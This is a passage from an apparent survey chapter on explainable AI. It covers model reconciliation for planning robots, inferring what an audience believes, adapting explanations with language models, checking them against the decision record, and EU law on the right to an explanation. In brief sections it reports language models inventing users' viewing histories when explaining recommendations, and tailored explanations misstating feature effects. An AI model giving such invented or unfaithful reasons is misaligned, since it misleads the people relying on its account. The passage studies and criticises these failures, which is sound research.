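The second condition is hard to meet. Suppose the nurse thinks that the wait at a locked door might be only a minute, and that a bed might be blocking the main corridor. "The door is locked" then fails the condition, because in one situation she considers possible, the bed, not the lock, caused the detour. Halpern and Pearl call such a fact a partial explanation. They measure its goodness by the probability that it caused the event, given that it is true. If the nurse thinks this probability is 90%, "the door is locked" has a goodness of 0.9. "The door adds a 5-minute wait" has a goodness of 1, because a wait that long is enough to cause the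 detour with or without a bed.

How much a person needs to hear also depends on how she thinks the world works. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) describes a forest fire that follows a lightning strike and a dropped match. If the listener believes either could have started the fire, each is an explanation on its own. If she believes it took both, only the two together explain the fire.

The basic definition doesn't require an explanation to be true, though Halpern and Pearl note that this requirement is easy to add. When a system explains its own decision, the fact it cites must also have affected that decision. The definition doesn't include a speaker either. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) adds one, who chooses what to tell a listener with a given uncertainty, and a machine needs a procedure for making that choice.

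### Finding the fewest corrections

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) propose explaining a decision by correcting the audience's beliefs that make it look wrong. They call this model reconciliation. They object that earlier planning systems explained plans only in terms of their own model of the task, which helps an expert who shares that model but few other people.

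The system works with two models of the same task. One is its own, and the other is the audience model, its representation of what the person believes. Each is a list of statements about the starting situation, the goal, and what every action requires, does and costs. A correction changes one statement in the audience model to match the system's model. The person has heard enough when the system's plan is the cheapest one in the corrected model:

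$$C(\pi^*,\widehat{M})=C^*_{\widehat{M}}$$

Here π* is the plan that needs explaining and *M̂* is the audience model after the corrections. The left side is the cost of π* in *M̂*, and the right side is the cost of the best plan in *M̂*.

To find the shortest explanation, the system works through these steps:

1. It lists the statements on which the two models differ.
2. It makes one correction at a time to the audience model and checks whether its own plan now comes out cheapest.
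3. If no single correction is enough, it tries pairs, then larger sets, and stops at the first set that works.

The nurse knows the main corridor takes 4 minutes and the service corridor 6, but she doesn't know about the locked door. A technician knows the door adds 5 minutes, but he believes building work still blocks the service corridor, although the work finished yesterday.

| Model | Main corridor | Service corridor | Best route |
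|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 9 | 6 | Service |
| Nurse, before | 4 | 6 | Main |
| Nurse, told of the 5-minute wait | 9 | 6 | Service |
| Technician, before | 9 | Blocked | Main |
| Technician, told that the service corridor is open | 9 | 6 | Service |

Each of them needs one fact and would have no use for the other's. The nurse may hold other mistaken beliefs, such as where the charging points are, but the search leaves these out because correcting them wouldn't change which route looks best.

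More simply, the robot could list every difference between the models, or only those that concern the actions in its own plan. The full list always works, but the difference that matters may be hard to find in it. The shorter list would fail with the nurse, because the robot didn't go through the main door and so would never mention the wait there.

Chakraborti and colleagues tested the search on three standard planning problems. They created the audience model by deleting random parts of the system's model. In a block-stacking problem, the two models differed in 10 places, and the shortest explanation needed only 2 or 3 corrections. In a delivery problem with 5 differences, the shortest explanation needed 4 or 5 corrections, so it was little or no shorter than a list of every difference.

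The search can also be slow. As the number of differences rose from 3 to 10, the time for one block-stacking problem rose from 18 seconds to almost two hours. A quicker version replaces the check for the optimal plan with rough tests, but it can stop too early. For two delivery problems, it returned 3 corrections when 5 were needed.

### How a short explanation comes undone

The shortest explanation may stop satisfying the nurse once she learns something else. Suppose staff can override the lock, which cuts the wait at the door to 1 minute, and a fast lift cuts the service route to 4 minutes. The robot knows both facts, so it compares 5 minutes through the door with 4 minutes by the service corridor and takes the corridor. The nurse doesn't know either fact, or that the door is locked. She will accept the robot's choice only if the service corridor looks strictly faster.

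| What the nurse has learned | Main corridor | Service corridor | Does she accept the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 6 | No |
| Lift | 4 | 4 | No |
| Wait | 9 | 6 | Yes |
| Wait, then override | 5 | 6 | No |
| Wait and lift | 9 | 4 | Yes |
| Wait and lift, then override | 5 | 4 | Yes |

If the robot mentions only the 5-minute wait, the nurse accepts its choice. But when a colleague then tells her about the override, she concludes that the robot should have used the main corridor, although everything she has heard is true. If the robot mentions both the wait and the lift, hearing about the override doesn't change her mind.

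Chakraborti and colleagues name four properties of explanations. An explanation is complete if the decision looks best to the person once she has heard it, and monotonic if the decision still looks best after any further true corrections. Telling the nurse about the wait alone is the shortest complete explanation, and telling her about both the wait and the lift is the shortest monotonic one. The paper also counts a tie as best, so a nurse who was happy with a tie would need to hear only about the lift. The other two properties are conciseness, which makes an explanation easier to take in, and computability, which is how easily the system can find it.

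The paper's example is a robot called Fetch, which topples over if it moves without first tucking in its arm and lowering its body. Its plan is to pick up a block, tuck in its arm, drive across the room and put the block down. A person who knows neither requirement thinks tucking in the arm is a waste of time. The shortest explanation is that the robot has to tuck in its arm before moving. If the person later learns that it also has to lower its body, the plan looks wrong again, because she doesn't know that tucking in the arm also lowers the body. The shortest monotonic explanation is that the robot has to lower its body before moving, and that tucking in the arm does this. This explanation leaves out the requirement to tuck in the arm, so the shortest monotonic explanation doesn't always include everything in the shortest explanation.

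Monotonic explanations are guaranteed to hold only for the decision they explain. When the lift is out of order, the service route takes 6 minutes again, and the robot would use the main corridor, which takes 5 with the override. A nurse who has heard only about the wait would compare 9 minutes with 6 and expect the robot to take the service corridor. She would make the same mistake if she had also heard about the lift. To predict the robot's route correctly, she has to know about the override, which neither explanation mentions.

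The search looks for facts that will make the audience accept a decision, so it can leave out facts the decision depended on. The nurse who hears only about the wait believes that the robot compared 9 with 6, when it actually compared 5 with 4. By the standard of faithfulness, this is a serious fault, even though everything the robot said was true. Chakraborti and colleagues do require each correction to agree with the system's own model, noting that without this rule a system could give explanations it knows to be false.

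### Whether people explain this way

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested model reconciliation on people in a follow-up, also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In their scenario, a robot searches a building after a disaster while a commander outside follows its progress on an old map. Rubble has closed some paths, and others have opened up.

In the first study, students played the robot. They saw the true map, the robot's route and the commander's outdated map, and they had to correct the outdated map until it showed that the route was possible and the best available. Each person explained 12 routes. The 12 people who had no further instructions mostly marked every difference between the maps. The researchers suggest they did this because there were few differences and no time limit. Another 10 people, whom the researchers asked to use as little information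 as possible, mostly produced the shortest complete explanation.

Both groups were more confident that such corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many people in the first group added written comments. Some participants compared the cost of the route with the cost of the alternatives. For the hospital robot, this would mean telling the nurse the two costs, 9 and 6, as well as the fact about the door.

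In the second study, 27 people played the commander in a game with 12 maps and had to decide whether the robot's route was the best one or merely possible. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Most people who asked for an explanation then answered correctly, but they could have done so by simply trusting the robot, because after a complete explanation the correct answer was always that the route was the best. Better evidence comes from a few maps on which some participants received only the corrections about the robot's own route. These corrections showed that the route was possible but not that it was the best, and most of those participants recognised the difference.

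The robot can also avoid having to explain itself by doing what people expect, but its routes then have a higher cost. In the game, the robot's preferred routes had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to explain. Routes that looked best on the commander's old map needed no corrections but had an average cost of 16. A compromise had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction. Even when the route was best on their own map, people asked for an explanation about a third of the time, perhaps because they found it hard to check the route themselves.

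The fewest corrections may not make the best explanation. According to the survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), several explanations of the same decision may tie for the fewest corrections, and people value some of them more than others, although the theory treats them as equal.

People may also change more of their beliefs than the explanation requires. *Human-Aware Belief Revision* (Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who believes that worried people have insomnia and that Charlie is worried. She then learns that Charlie sleeps well because he has a way of coping. She could treat him as an exception, but she might also give up her general belief about worried people. Vasileiou and Yeoh conclude from two studies with human participants that people tend to make larger changes than consistency requires and don't reliably keep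 their general rules. Most model reconciliation systems assume that people make the smallest possible change. If a nurse heard about one locked door and decided that the main corridor is always slow, the robot's audience model would be wrong about her.

### Finding out what the audience believes

The researchers in the disaster studies knew what the participants believed about the building because they had supplied the maps. The 2017 paper likewise assumes that the system already has a full and accurate model of its audience. A robot in a hospital has to acquire that model first.

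The amount of detail the user model needs varies. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) notes that some systems store only a label for whether the user understands the robot, while others store a complete planning problem. A label can only indicate that the user is missing a fact, so the robot needs a more detailed model to work out which one.

The easiest method is to assume what each type of person knows. The robot could assume that nurses know the corridors but not which doors are locked today. If it can't tell whether it is talking to the nurse or the technician, it could mention both the wait at the door and the open service corridor, though each would then hear one fact they don't need. With many possible listeners, the explanation would become very long. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) notes that identifying the right listener instead may take many questions. It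 avoids both problems by training a model in advance to predict how an explanation will affect the person, and using this in place of the user's mental model. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) attaches probabilities to the person's possible beliefs, but leaves open how to find out what those beliefs are.

A robot that meets the same people every day can also remember what it has told them. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) describes a system that keeps a record of each user's knowledge and passes it to a language model, which adjusts the level of detail in the explanations. The system used the record well in tests, but the effect on actual users is still unknown.

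#### Asking, and listening to objections

*On Model Reconciliation* (2022) describes a dialogue in which a robot starts without knowing a person's model and learns about it from her objections, so she doesn't have to fill in a questionnaire first. The robot begins by presenting its plan. If she replies that the plan can't work, her reason reveals a belief that the robot can correct. If she rejects part of the explanation, the robot leaves that part out of its next attempt. If she proposes a plan she thinks is better, the robot looks for the reason why that plan isn't the best one in its own model.

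This would work well in the corridor example, and neither the nurse nor the technician would have to list everything they believe. If the nurse says, "but the main corridor only takes 4 minutes", the robot checks her route against its own model, finds the 5-minute wait and tells her about it. If the technician says that nobody can get through the service corridor, the robot can work out that it should tell him the building work has finished.

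The robot doesn't need an audience model if the person asks about a specific alternative. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats such a question as a constraint on the plan. If the nurse asked "why not the main corridor?", the robot would plan a trip that has to use it and report that this takes 9 minutes instead of 6. She might have to ask again to find out why the corridor is slower today.

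A robot needs some sign that a person wants an explanation before it chooses what to say. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) reports an online survey in which people considered scenarios with a household robot, rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted the robot to explain itself. More surprised people were more likely to want an explanation. The relationship was statistically very clear but only moderately strong (a pseudo *R*² of 0.21), so a robot can't rely on surprise alone to decide when to explain itself. A robot may also be able to use inverse planning to infer people's beliefs from their actions.

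#### Reading beliefs from a question

A question often reveals what the person asking it believes. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a wheelchair with a robotic arm for people with severe motor impairments. A user who asks "why can you not grasp the apple?" implies that the robot knows what an apple is, has detected this one and can pick it up. At least one of these beliefs is probably wrong.

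A language model extracts the action and the object from the question and compares them with the robot's own records, in this order:

1. Does the robot know this kind of object at all?
2. Is the action in fact available? If so, the robot replies that it can do it after all.
3. Has the robot detected the object in the room?
4. Is an unmet condition blocking the action? If not, the robot assumes that it was never trained to do it.

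The robot stops searching when one of these answers accounts for the problem, and it reports that answer. If a user asks why it can't pour into the green mug, the robot may reply that it first needs to be holding the bottle. It needs to find only the mistaken belief revealed by the question, so it never builds a full model of the user's beliefs.

Besch and colleagues tested the system in simulation on 40 situations, each run three times. It correctly explained all the failures caused by an undetected object and 78.79% of those caused by an unmet condition. Many of the mistakes came from odd names in the robot's records. For example, a kitchen cabinet was listed by its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes mistook for an Ikea bag. Adding a small dictionary of such terms raised the score for unmet conditions to 92.42%. A similar model that received the camera image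 and a general description of the robot, but not the robot's records, did considerably worse.

One of the researchers and a language model judged the answers, and the reported figures average their verdicts. The same model had produced the answers, though its verdicts closely matched the researcher's. There was no user study, so the results measure how often the robot found the right discrepancy, not whether people understood the explanation.

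#### Letting a language model predict beliefs

A language model could also guess what someone believes from the whole conversation. This depends on its theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. A survey in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025) found that language models matched people on some standard tests but did badly on harder ones, and that simple changes to a question could mislead them. Much of this evidence comes from older models such as GPT-4, so current ones may do better. If the model guesses wrong, it may give the nurse a fluent explanation that doesn't answer her question.

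Even a good model of the audience may not make explanations useful. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) reviews studies in which people found robots that reason about human beliefs more helpful and more trustworthy. It also cites a 2022 study by Yuan and colleagues as evidence that a robot's explanations may not improve people's understanding or decisions. The review found that none of the studies it covered assessed its robot by the criteria XAI researchers use for explanations. People's good opinion of these robots is therefore weak evidence that the explanations work.

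### When the audience is right

Model reconciliation normally changes only the audience's beliefs. *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (2019) states the underlying assumption that the robot treats its own model as correct, since it would already have fixed any error it knew about. But the paper adds that an explanation may lead someone to report an error. For example, when the robot tells the nurse that the main door is locked, she may reply that she has just unlocked it.

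Besch and colleagues' robot can act on such replies. If it explains that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can answer that it is closed, and the robot overwrites its record. If the user insists that a missing object is on the table, a model that can interpret images searches the camera image for it and may suggest moving the wheelchair to get a better view. These suggestions were correct in 78.12% of the tests. If the robot still can't detect the object, it accepts the user's claim and asks the user to guide the arm towards it. This lets users correct only the robot's information about the current scene. Teaching it a new kind of object or a new skill usually requires an expert.

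People make mistakes too, so a robot that always accepts corrections will sometimes replace a true belief with a false one. Suppose the robot hasn't yet chosen a route when the nurse says that the main door is open. If she is right, the main corridor takes 4 minutes, and if she is wrong, it takes 9. With a probability *p* that she is right, the expected time is

$$4p+9(1-p)=9-5p$$

This is less than the 6 minutes for the service corridor only if *p* is above 0.6. The robot should therefore believe a nurse who is standing at the door, but perhaps not one who walked past it an hour ago. Checking the door system again would be better than relying on either nurse.

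*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) assumes that neither the person nor the robot has complete information. The person can start the exchange by interrupting the robot, or the robot can start it by asking her why she isn't doing what it expected. A language model then infers from her answer which of them is missing information and which facts would supply it. The robot either updates its own model and says what it has changed, or tells her the fact she was missing. In both cases she repeats what the robot has said, to make sure that they agree. The aim is for each to be able to predict what the other will do.

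Moorman and colleagues propose to test this with people and a robot who prepare a dinner party together, but they report no results. In the planned experiment, both sides start with facts that are true but incomplete, so the correct picture is everything the two of them know. The nurse and the robot have a harder problem when one believes the door is locked and the other believes it is open. They can't settle that by pooling their beliefs, so somebody has to look at the door.

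The nurse could also object that the service corridor is too warm for the sample, and looking at the door won't settle that. She has no false belief for the robot to correct, so if she is right, the robot's designers have to change the planner.

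## Choosing content and wording for a particular audience

Once the robot has identified which fact the nurse is missing, it still has to work out which contrast she is asking about and choose which few reasons to give, how much detail to add and which words to use. It also has to decide whether to answer immediately or ask her a question first.

### How people explain to each other

People make these choices every day, and researchers in philosophy and psychology have studied how they do it. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on the subject and drew out four findings that he thought most AI researchers didn't know:

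- People ask contrastive questions, even if they name only one of the two alternatives.
- People select. Nobody expects the complete cause of an event, so the explainer picks one or two causes out of what may be an infinite number.
- Causes explain better than probabilities. "Robots use this corridor on 80% of mornings" won't satisfy the nurse unless she also hears why they do.
- Explaining is social. The explainer passes on knowledge in a conversation and adapts it to what he or she believes the other person believes.

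Miller warns against leaving the choice of content and wording to the intuition of the people who build the system. Because they understand the system best, they are poor judges of what would help someone who doesn't understand it.

But people select causes in a biased way, so their habits are not always a good model for a machine. Miller's review covers several things that influence which causes people select, including how abnormal a cause is and who was responsible for it. Suppose the technician locked the main door by mistake. A porter explaining the robot's detour might well mention the mistake, because it is unusual and somebody is to blame for it. But the mistake did not affect the robot's choice of route. Its record contains only a locked door and a 5-minute wait, and it would have taken the same route if the technician had locked the door on purpose.

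### Two answers from the same rationale

The robot's decision record compares 9 minutes by the main corridor (4 without the wait) with 6 minutes by the service corridor. The robot can use this record to answer two different questions from the nurse.

| Choice | "Why this corridor?" | "Why not wait?" |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Service corridor or main corridor | Detour or waiting at the door |
| What she already knows | The usual time for each corridor | The usual times, and that the door is locked |
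| Reasons to give | The locked door | The length of each delay, and the goal |
| Answer | "The main door is locked, so this way is 3 minutes faster." | "The wait is 5 minutes and this way adds only 2. I have to deliver the sample as soon as possible." |

Both answers are true and come from the same comparison, but neither would suit the other question. A nurse who asks "why not wait?" already knows about the door, but she may think the sample is routine. If she does, the two delays won't explain much until she knows the goal.

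The robot can also misjudge the contrast a person has in mind. A nurse whose patients are asleep may ask "why this corridor?" because she wants the robot to use a quieter one. An answer about the door would be correct, but she still wouldn't know whether anyone had considered the patients. The record includes no comparison of noise, so a truthful answer to her question is that the robot compared only travel times.

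How much detail to give depends on what the person will do with the answer, so an explanation written for one audience may be useless to another. In *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022) describe a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. To improve the car, the developer needs to know how it interpreted its sensor data. The passenger may need to know only that the car hit the wall to save a life. A court deciding who pays for the wall needs to know the rules behind the car's decision.

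The person's knowledge also affects the level of detail and determines the vocabulary. In another of Gilpin and colleagues' examples, a radiologist wants to know about the visual features of an X-ray, while other doctors want to know how to interpret it. The robot could tell an engineer that the door system reported a lock at 10:01, that this added 300 seconds to the main route, and that the planner chose 360 seconds over 540. The nurse would have to convert the seconds to minutes, and she does not need the time of the report.

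A listener's satisfaction is a poor test of whether these choices were right. Gilpin and colleagues cite 1978 work by the psychologist Ellen Langer, who found that people accept an empty reason if it has the form of an explanation. Some people would probably accept "I am going this way because this is the way I have to go" from the robot.

### Answering at once or in dialogue

A single answer is enough only if the nurse already knows what she wants explained. Some researchers argue that people often work this out during the conversation, so the listener helps to decide what is explained. Suppose an algorithm advises a job seeker to train in an unusual combination of subjects. She may want a justification so that she can challenge the advice, or she may accept it and want to know what to do next. If she then learns that health services need people with these skills, she may start asking about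 jobs she had never considered.

In this account, the explainer watches for signs of understanding or confusion and gives more or less help in response. The listener takes part by nodding, objecting or drawing a wrong conclusion aloud. Clark and Krych found that pairs who couldn't monitor each other made eight times as many errors in a joint task as pairs who could. The task was not explaining a decision, so the difference may be smaller for explanations.

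The robot should usually give a short answer and then let the nurse ask for more. Most nurses who ask "why this corridor?" mean "rather than the main one", and correcting an occasional wrong guess takes less time than asking every nurse what they meant. The robot should ask first if the likely meanings of a question need different answers and a wrong guess would do harm. For example, a nurse who asks "why did you stop?" may want to know whether the robot has broken down or whether there is something dangerous on the floor.

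A letter to a loan applicant has to explain more at once, because the writer can't see her reaction. It should state which contrast it explains, such as why the bank refused the loan rather than offering a smaller one, and tell her how to ask about a different contrast.

### How well language models hit the intended level

A language model can rewrite an explanation for a child or a physicist in seconds, but the rewriting doesn't always work. In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) tested this with general "why" questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall. They asked GPT-4 to explain each answer to adults with an elementary school, high school or graduate school education. They told it to leave out greetings and ornamental words so that it would adapt the knowledge in the answer and not just the tone.

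Raters then acted as educators. They read an explanation without knowing its intended audience and chose the level it suited best. The study covered 400 questions, with three explanations per question and three raters per explanation. The majority's choice matched the intended level only about half the time, compared with about a third for random guessing. Raters thought most of the explanations suited high school, and they placed some elementary ones at graduate level.

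For comparison, the researchers searched the web by hand for explanations at each level, using a Reddit forum for simple explanations, blogs for high school and research papers for graduate school. These explanations matched the intended level 79% of the time, though they covered only 40 questions. In a separate study, people judged GPT-4's explanations to be about 20% less suited to their own needs than the hand-picked ones.

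The model was GPT-4-0613, a version from June 2023, so the 50% is weak evidence about current models. Joshi and colleagues also used readability formulas to test three newer but small models, and the scores for different levels again overlapped. Education is a crude guide to what somebody knows, since a nurse and an engineer may both have degrees while only the engineer knows what a route planner is.

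An explanation that suits its audience can also be less accurate. In *Are Today's LLMs Ready to Explain Well-Being Concepts?*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) had ten models explain 2,194 concepts to the general public and to experts. Two other language models scored each explanation's accuracy from 1 to 5 by comparing it with definitions from Wikipedia and a dictionary. DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.72 for the public and 3.41 for experts, and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 4.73 and 3.72.

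Jiang and colleagues conclude that models are more likely to make things up when they write for experts. This is plausible because more detail gives a model more chances to be wrong. But an expert explanation may depart from a dictionary definition for good reasons, and the judges agreed less with human raters on the expert versions. The drop in scores therefore probably overstates the drop in accuracy.

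### Steering a model towards a group

Instead of describing the audience in the prompt, researchers can change the model's activations while it writes. Fichtel, Prange and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Attribute-Based Activation Steering of LLMs for Group-Specific Explanation Generation*, do this for eleven groups, including biologists, philosophers and game developers. The method has these steps:

1. Collect answers that members of the group wrote on Stack Exchange, a set of question-and-answer forums.
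2. Have a language model list attributes of the writers' style and knowledge, such as "includes code snippets" or "understands game development", and keep the ones most typical of the group.
3. For each attribute, run the model on a sentence stating it and on a sentence denying it, and subtract one set of activations from the other.
4. Add a weighted sum of these differences to the activations in a few layers while the model writes its explanation.

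The activations *a* in one of these layers become

$$\hat{a}=a+\lambda\sum_j w_j\,(a_j^{+}-a_j^{-})$$

Here *a*ⱼ⁺ and *a*ⱼ⁻ are the activations for attribute *j* and its denial, *w*ⱼ is larger for attributes more typical of the group, and λ sets the steering strength.

Nine experts from three of the groups rated explanations that a small model, Qwen 7B, had written for their own group. The table shows their average ratings out of 5.

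| | Prompt naming the group | Earlier steering method | Attribute steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored to the group | 3.12 | 3.46 | 4.17 |
| Plausible | 4.56 | 2.75 | 3.87 |
| Helpful | 4.03 | 2.70 | 3.64 |

Attribute steering produced the best-tailored explanations, but the experts found them less plausible than the prompted ones and no more helpful. An automatic check of facts in answers to science questions showed the same trade-off, with a factuality score of 0.322 for the simple prompt and 0.225 for attribute steering. Fichtel and colleagues trust only the differences between such scores, because the check relies on language models.

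One of their examples shows how tailoring an explanation to an audience can leave out much of the subject. The question was how DNA works, and the audience was game developers. The explanation produced by prompting described the double helix, the four bases and how proteins are made, then added a sentence about games. The one produced by steering compared DNA to a game's code, genes to functions, and notes on DNA sequences to comments in a program. A developer would recognise everything in it, but it never mentions bases or proteins. The earlier steering method produced mostly code.

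In the expert study, the steered model's prompt also included the attributes, while the simple prompt did not, so the ratings can't show how much of the difference came from changing the activations. The experts also often disagreed with each other.

### Planning, writing and checking in separate steps

A system can reduce the risk of losing content by deciding what an explanation will say before adapting its wording. In *Who Are You Explaining To?*, Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) present XstrAI, which explains predictions of diabetes and stroke to patients, clinicians and data scientists. Each prediction comes with a card, the same for every reader, that lists the patient's data, the model's output, the SHAP scores and the claims the text must not make.

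Three language model agents then work from the card. One plans the explanation for a particular reader, including the order of the features and the tone. Another writes the text. A third checks whether the text sticks to the card, keeps the direction and relative size of each score, avoids medical advice and claims about causes, and suits the reader. If the text fails, the checker sends it back, up to twice.

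In one case, the checker caught a serious error in a draft for a patient. The draft listed high blood pressure and gender among the reasons the model had predicted a stroke, although both had negative scores, meaning they had lowered the prediction. The checker told the writer to separate the features that raised the prediction from those that lowered it.

Three other language models correctly identified the intended reader of every text. They ranked XstrAI's texts for clinicians and patients above those of the competing systems, but a single well-written prompt did better for data scientists. Only 15 people rated the texts, five for each type of reader. The patient group, who were members of the public, gave them 4.2 out of 5 for being understandable but only 3.0 for increasing their trust.

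When a language model extracted the direction of each feature from the texts, the direction matched the SHAP score on the card every time in texts for clinicians and data scientists, but only 70% of the time in texts for patients. Some of the mismatches may come from vague wording rather than errors. But a simple prompt that told a model to write for a patient kept the match at 99%, so plain language can preserve the direction.

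The patient texts also changed the order of the features. Features that a patient can change, such as weight, moved up 0.62 places on average, and features such as age moved down 0.31. Musicco and colleagues intended this, and a patient may well prefer it. But a patient who reads about her weight first is likely to think that it had the most influence on the model's output. The text could avoid this by stating that age had the most influence, and that weight had the most among the things she can change.

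### Reasons invented to suit the reader

If a language model lacks the information it needs to address a particular person, it may make it up. Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) found this in explanations of film recommendations in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*. Their recommender links a film the user has watched to a new one through something the two films share, so it might recommend *Dark Water* because the user watched *Interstellar* and both are dramas.

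The researchers asked a language model to explain such recommendations using 18 different prompts. Some prompts included the link or the films the user had watched, some described the user as a layperson, and some stated that the explanation should make the system more transparent. When a prompt contained nothing about the user's preferences, the model made up a viewing history or a favourite genre, as did two other models.

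In one study, 216 participants each rated explanations from one of five prompts on qualities such as transparency and persuasiveness. The highest average rating, 3.63 out of 5, went to a prompt that instructed the model to be transparent to a layperson but included neither the user's history nor the real link behind the recommendation. Any claim in those explanations about the user's tastes or the reason for the recommendation could be right only by luck. The lowest average, 3.12, went to the prompt that supplied only the real link.

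The participants rated recommendations made for other people. Those people might have noticed that the explanations mentioned films they had never watched. Length may also explain part of the result, because people generally gave longer explanations higher ratings and the explanations based on the real link averaged about one sentence. Still, neither the participants nor the 14 language models that rated the same texts reliably detected the invented details, and Wardatzky and colleagues recommend checking the facts separately.

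### Checking each version against the rationale

In all these studies, changes meant to suit the reader also changed the content. This is hard to notice from one version alone, because a well-adapted explanation reads smoothly whether or not it is true. Breaking each version into single claims and comparing them with the same rationale makes the changes in content much easier to notice.

Suppose a language model turns the robot's decision record into three explanations. The nurse reads, "The main door is locked, so this way is 3 minutes faster." The engineer reads the version that gives the time in seconds. A patient waiting for the result reads, "The main corridor is closed, so the robot is taking a safer way with your sample."

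| Version | Claim | Decision record |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | The main door is locked | Agrees |
| Nurse | This way is 3 minutes faster | Agrees (6 minutes against 9) |
| Engineer | The lock added 300 seconds | Agrees |
| Engineer | The planner chose 360 seconds over 540 | Agrees |
| Patient | The main corridor is closed | Disagrees: the robot could have waited 5 minutes |
| Patient | This way is safer | Not in the record |

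The patient's version is the friendliest of the three, but it is the only one that the record doesn't fully support. "A door on the usual route is locked, so the robot is taking a quicker way" would be just as easy to read, and the record supports both of its claims.

The list should include claims that the text only implies. Putting a feature first suggests that it mattered most, and a heading such as "Why the model predicted a stroke" implies that everything below it is a reason for the prediction. XstrAI's checker caught the error by reading the heading this way.

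A short explanation has to leave things out, and this is often fine. To find harmful omissions, the person checking can ask what the reader would expect in a slightly different case after reading the explanation. For example, if the wait at the door were only 1 minute, the robot would take the main corridor. A patient who believes the corridor is closed would not expect that, but the nurse could work it out because she knows the main corridor normally takes 4 minutes.

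A second language model can do much of this work, but a person should still check a sample, because XstrAI's patient texts matched the scores only 70% of the time even after its checker had approved them. The method also can't find errors in the rationale itself, such as when a record omits the influence of a crowding predictor. For XstrAI, agreement with the card shows only that the text reports the SHAP scores correctly.

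### What European law requires

People affected by some automated decisions have a right to an explanation, whereas the nurse can ask the robot for one but has no particular right to it. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved in such decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22, which concerned the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because, according to the company's automated assessment, her credit was insufficient.

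The court held that the company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It may be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result. If the company objects that this would reveal trade secrets, it has to show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the customer's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

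The ruling therefore calls for an explanation that is faithful and suited to a layperson. A list of SHAP scores would be a weak explanation because it doesn't answer "what if" questions.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives a person the right to ask the organisation that uses a system for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The annex includes software that filters job applications, so April could ask Herbert's company why she was not on the shortlist. If Herbert simply followed the software without knowing the reasons for its output, he could describe its role but could tell her little about the decision.

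Article 86 of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so the postponement doesn't obviously cover it. April would need to check the amended timetable before relying on the right.

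## Testing whether the audience understood

An explanation can be true and suited to its reader but still teach her nothing. Suppose the hospital robot tells the nurse that the main door is locked, so the service corridor is 3 minutes faster. If someone asks whether she understood, she will probably say yes. A better test is to ask her which way the robot will go tomorrow, when the wait at the door is only 1 minute.

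### Why ratings don't settle the matter

In many studies, people rate how well they understood a system and how much they trust it. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), for example, people rated both higher when a language model had added written explanations to XAI charts. Such ratings can show whether people will bother to read an explanation, but they are poor evidence of understanding because people who misunderstand usually don't know it.

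In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues showed people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI system, right 75% of the time, recommended an answer. It gave its reasons either as a list of the ingredients it had recognised or as four photographs of similar meals. People preferred and trusted the lists, but they recognised the system's errors better with the photographs.

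Ratings are also easy to manipulate. Buçinca and her co-authors cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much after misleading explanations as after truthful ones that revealed the bias. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reports that, in earlier comparisons, people's ratings of a system's explainability correlated strongly with their trust in it but only modestly with their accuracy.

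### Four tests and their comparison groups

Researchers can instead test whether an explanation lets people do something they couldn't do without it. The table lists four such tests, from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What to measure | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next decision | Share of new decisions that people predict correctly | People who saw the same past decisions without explanations |
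| Spotting errors | Share of wrong outputs that people identify, and share of right ones they mistake for errors | People who see only the outputs |
| Doing the task better | Accuracy and time on the real task | People working alone, people who see only the system's output, and the system alone |
| Knowing when to overrule | Share of right advice that people follow, and share of wrong advice they overrule | People who get the same advice without explanations |

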